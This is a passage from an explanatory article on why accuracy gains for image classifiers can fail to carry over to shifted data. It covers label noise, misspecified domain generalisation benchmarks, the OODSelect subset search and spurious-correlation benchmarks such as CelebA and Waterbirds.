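| 1 | 92% | 76% | 98% | 86% |

For each network, more weight on the background raises reference accuracy and lowers accuracy on the new images. A study that keeps only the version of each network with the highest reference accuracy would report just the last row, where the stronger network is more accurate on both sets and higher accuracy seems to carry over. It would leave out the versions in the first row, which are about eight points more accurate on the new images.

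The usual trends are compatible with this argument. If everyone chooses models by reference accuracy, the trend among the chosen models is the one that matters for comparing them. But that trend can't show that reference accuracy is the best way to choose. The same limit applies to the ImageNet studies, whose networks are mostly published ones that their designers tuned on ImageNet. Similarly, as noted earlier, stronger fine-tuning barely changed CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but lowered its accuracy elsewhere by up to 8 points.

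### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that two ordinary properties of a dataset, label noise and a large number of nuisance features, can be enough to break the trend or turn it downwards. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, and nuisance features are properties of an image that have nothing to do with its class.

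A large network that trains for long enough fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The features that define a class can't predict the wrong labels, so the network memorises those labels by putting weight on nuisance features. This reduces accuracy only slightly on held-out images from the same source. On images from a new source, the nuisance features take different values, and the weights on them start to cause errors.

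Training can therefore improve a network on one test set and damage it on another at the same time. Suppose the network's useful signal grows from 1 to 1.5 (in units of its noise) as training goes on, while the push from nuisance features on the new images grows from 0.5 to 1.5. The push favours one of two equally common classes, so accuracy on the new images is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(s-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(s+b)$$

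where *s* is the signal and *b* the push.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal *s* | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Push *b* on new images | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy on the original source | 84% | 93% |
| Accuracy on the new source | 81% | 75% |

Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on the new data. The bound depends on the amount of noise and on the nuisance features. They then demonstrated the effect on synthetic and real datasets.

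Spurious correlations make the problem worse. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) analyses data with a few features that define the class, a few that only correlate with it, and many nuisance features. It assumes that the defining features would separate the classes if every label were correct. Wrong labels change which features are easiest to learn. Suppose that shape defines the class, a quarter of the training labels are wrong, and colour agrees with 90% of the labels as given. A network that relies on shape then has to memorise 25% of the images, while one that relies on colour has to memorise only 10%.

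It is less clear whether more data helps. Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets don't solve the problem and may make it worse, perhaps because a dataset with ten times as many images also has ten times as many wrong labels to memorise. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that more data did help on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour misleadingly predicts the label. With ordinary training, accuracy on the shifted digits rose from 69% with 500 training images to 90% with 2,000, and the gap to a network trained without colour shrank from 13 points to 3.

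ImageNet also has many wrong labels, yet its ranking of models held up well on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so wrong labels alone don't reverse a ranking. A reversal also requires the new images to differ in the features that networks used to memorise those labels.

### What a test of spurious correlations needs

Domain generalisation methods train networks for data from unseen sources, and many are designed to make the network ignore spurious correlations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets in a shared testbed called DomainBed, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. Together with the linear trends, this result could mean that spurious correlations are rarely a serious problem.

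Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the test sets. If the background predicts the label in the new images almost as well as in the old ones, a network that uses the background gains on both. Such a test set can't expose the network's reliance on the background, and they call it misspecified. (Olawale Salaudeen also co-wrote *ImageNot*, which treats a stable order as the mark of a good benchmark.)

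*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the work, states that a test is useful only if the spurious correlation is reversed in the new data or its signal is weak enough relative to its noise. Under this condition, the strong positive trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data disappears.

"Weak enough" can be a demanding requirement. In the invented example, if the background keeps a fraction *k* of its original strength in the new images, the version of the weaker network that weighs both clues equally has an accuracy of Φ((1 + *k*)/√2), while the version that uses only shape stays at 84%.

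| Strength of the background clue in the new images | Uses both clues | Uses only shape |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (*k* = 1) | 92% | 84% |
| Half (*k* = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |
| *k* = 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| None (*k* = 0) | 76% | 84% |
| Nearly reversed (*k* = −0.9) | 53% | 84% |

The shortcut becomes harmful only when the background loses about 59% of its strength. A test set on which the background loses half its strength would be a real shift, and it would reduce both accuracy and the lead of the network that uses the shortcut, but that network would still rank higher.

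Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the main image and text benchmarks in DomainBed and in WILDS, a suite of shifts from practical applications. Most still showed a linear trend, and only a few met the condition. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on seven standard test sets before selecting any images, so the full sets do not meet the condition. Two of the seven consist of tumour slides, on which Miller and colleagues found no precise trend, so whether a benchmark meets the condition can depend on which networks the auditor trains.

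ColoredMNIST is built so that higher accuracy on some versions of the dataset can fail to carry over to another. A digit's colour agrees with its label 90%, 80% or only 10% of the time, depending on the version, so a classifier that relies on colour alone gets those same accuracies. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two versions and badly on the third. Adding training digits with a weaker correlation in the usual direction didn't solve the problem. Adding digits with a reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because colour was then no longer a reliable cue in the training data.

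Real examples are harder to find. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients in the training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to detect the tube. A valid test would use X-rays of untreated patients. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change these correlations.

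A benchmark can lack a linear trend without being valid, because small or repetitive test sets also scatter the accuracies, as the experiment with near-copies on CIFAR-10 showed. Nor does a linear trend prove that a shift is harmless, since the networks may all rely on a shortcut to the same degree. This may be why their order largely holds on ObjectNet, even though its objects were photographed in randomly chosen rooms. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues did not audit ObjectNet.

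Their criticism is strongest against using these datasets to compare methods for removing spurious correlations. The datasets are still useful for predicting which network will do best on average at new locations similar to the test locations, and for that purpose the trend is good news.

### Searching a test set for images that reverse the order

An average can also hide a reversal that affects only some images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such images. They trained between 710 and 4,200 networks on each dataset, measured each network's reference accuracy, and recorded which new images it classified correctly. Then they searched for the subset of new images on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with reference accuracy.

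There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every new image *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}},\, \text{acc}_{\mathbf{s}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where acc with the subscript **s** is each network's accuracy on the weighted images, on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total close to the chosen subset size *S*. The search uses 60% of the networks, another 20% serve to choose its settings, and the correlations reported below come from the remaining 20%.

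The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. None of the reference sets is ImageNet, though many of the networks started from ImageNet weights.

| New data | Images or comments | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
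| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
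| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change when they use rank correlations, which outliers affect less. That holds for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive for two, hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few extreme networks probably produced the negative figures there. For hospital 5, the rank correlation does fall to −0.71 on a smaller subset of 15,000 patches. For the sketches, it was clearly negative only on a subset of 20 images.

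### Does such a search always find something?

With only two networks, a search for a subset of images that reverses their ranking always succeeds unless the more accurate network is right on every image the other gets right. If B is right and A wrong on 13% of the images, and A is right and B wrong on 3%, B leads by 10 points. Removing images that account for 11 of those 13 percentage points puts A ahead on the remaining 89%. A large subset on which the ranking reverses is therefore not evidence that anything is wrong with B.

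The same arithmetic applies to the subset sizes in the table. Adding images that every network gets right, or that every network gets wrong, doesn't change the order of the networks on a subset. The 77% for the chest X-rays means that removing 23% of the images, chosen for this purpose, is enough to reverse the trend, not that better networks do worse on 77% of the images.

In reply to the objection, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that a subset that reverses the ranking of hundreds of networks is "not guaranteed to exist", because most of the stronger networks have to misclassify the same images. If those networks made their extra mistakes at random, a subset chosen with one group of networks would not reverse the order of another group. But the subsets also reversed the order of networks not used in the search. This also held for chest X-rays when the two groups contained different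 families of architecture, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although the strength of the correlation changed.

The subsets that OODSelect chose were also compared with two controls. Randomly chosen subsets of any reasonable size kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images usually gave a correlation near zero, as expected if almost every network gets them wrong. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't usually reverse the order of the networks. Hospital 5 is an exception, with a rank correlation of −0.74 on its 2,500 hardest patches and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

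OODSelect measured the reversal only on the images it chose, so the results show that the reversal extends to other networks, but not that it extends to other images of the same kind. To test that, researchers would have to describe what the chosen images have in common and collect more like them.

The team could partly describe how the chosen chest X-rays differed from the rest. Better networks did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest area. One of the pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the chosen images and 61% of all the new ones. The share of patients with support devices, such as tubes, also differed. These differences are modest, and with 55,000 images even small ones are statistically significant. The chosen animal photographs tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals, while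 the others showed animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. When the team asked language and vision models to describe the differences automatically, the results were inconsistent.

For zero-shot models trained on images and text, accuracy on the chosen subsets still correlated positively with reference accuracy, from 0.62 on the photo collection to 1.00 on the tumour slides. This suggests that the reversal comes from what networks learn from the reference data, not from anything odd about the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the positive correlation as robustness, because these models either had not trained specifically on the reference data or may have seen all of the images on the web.

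The first version of their paper said the positive trend is "often" an artefact of averaging, and the published version says it "can be". The softer wording fits the evidence better. The average correctly shows which network makes fewer mistakes over all the new images, but it is a poor guide for a patient in a group on which that network does worse.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

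If the usual test sets are unsuitable, researchers can instead use benchmarks built around a known spurious correlation. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Few of the men are blond, so networks learn to use gender as a clue and fail on blond men. In Waterbirds, the clue is the background behind the bird. Researchers judge a method by its accuracy on the groups where the clue is misleading.

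A useful benchmark of this kind should be hard for ordinary training, and the gap in scores between good and bad methods should be larger than the noise. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should also rank methods in a similar order. In published results the rankings often differ, so a method that comes first on one benchmark may be mediocre on another.

Differences between the shifts explain some of the disagreement. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring in new features, such as an unfamiliar drawing style, from shifts that change how a feature relates to the label. Methods that did well on one kind had limited success on the other. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes a similar distinction. In ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly, which favours methods that use group information or match simple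 statistics across sources. The shifts in DomainBed's datasets are subtler and involve many features at once, and the conditions under which those methods work are less likely to hold.

The ranking of robustness methods therefore depends on the test set at least as much as the ranking of architectures does. Someone worried about a particular shortcut, such as chest tubes or hospital stains, learns more from a test set in which that shortcut no longer predicts the label than from the average over a suite of benchmarks. Building such a test set requires knowing the shortcut, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could not say which features had misled the networks on tissue slides.
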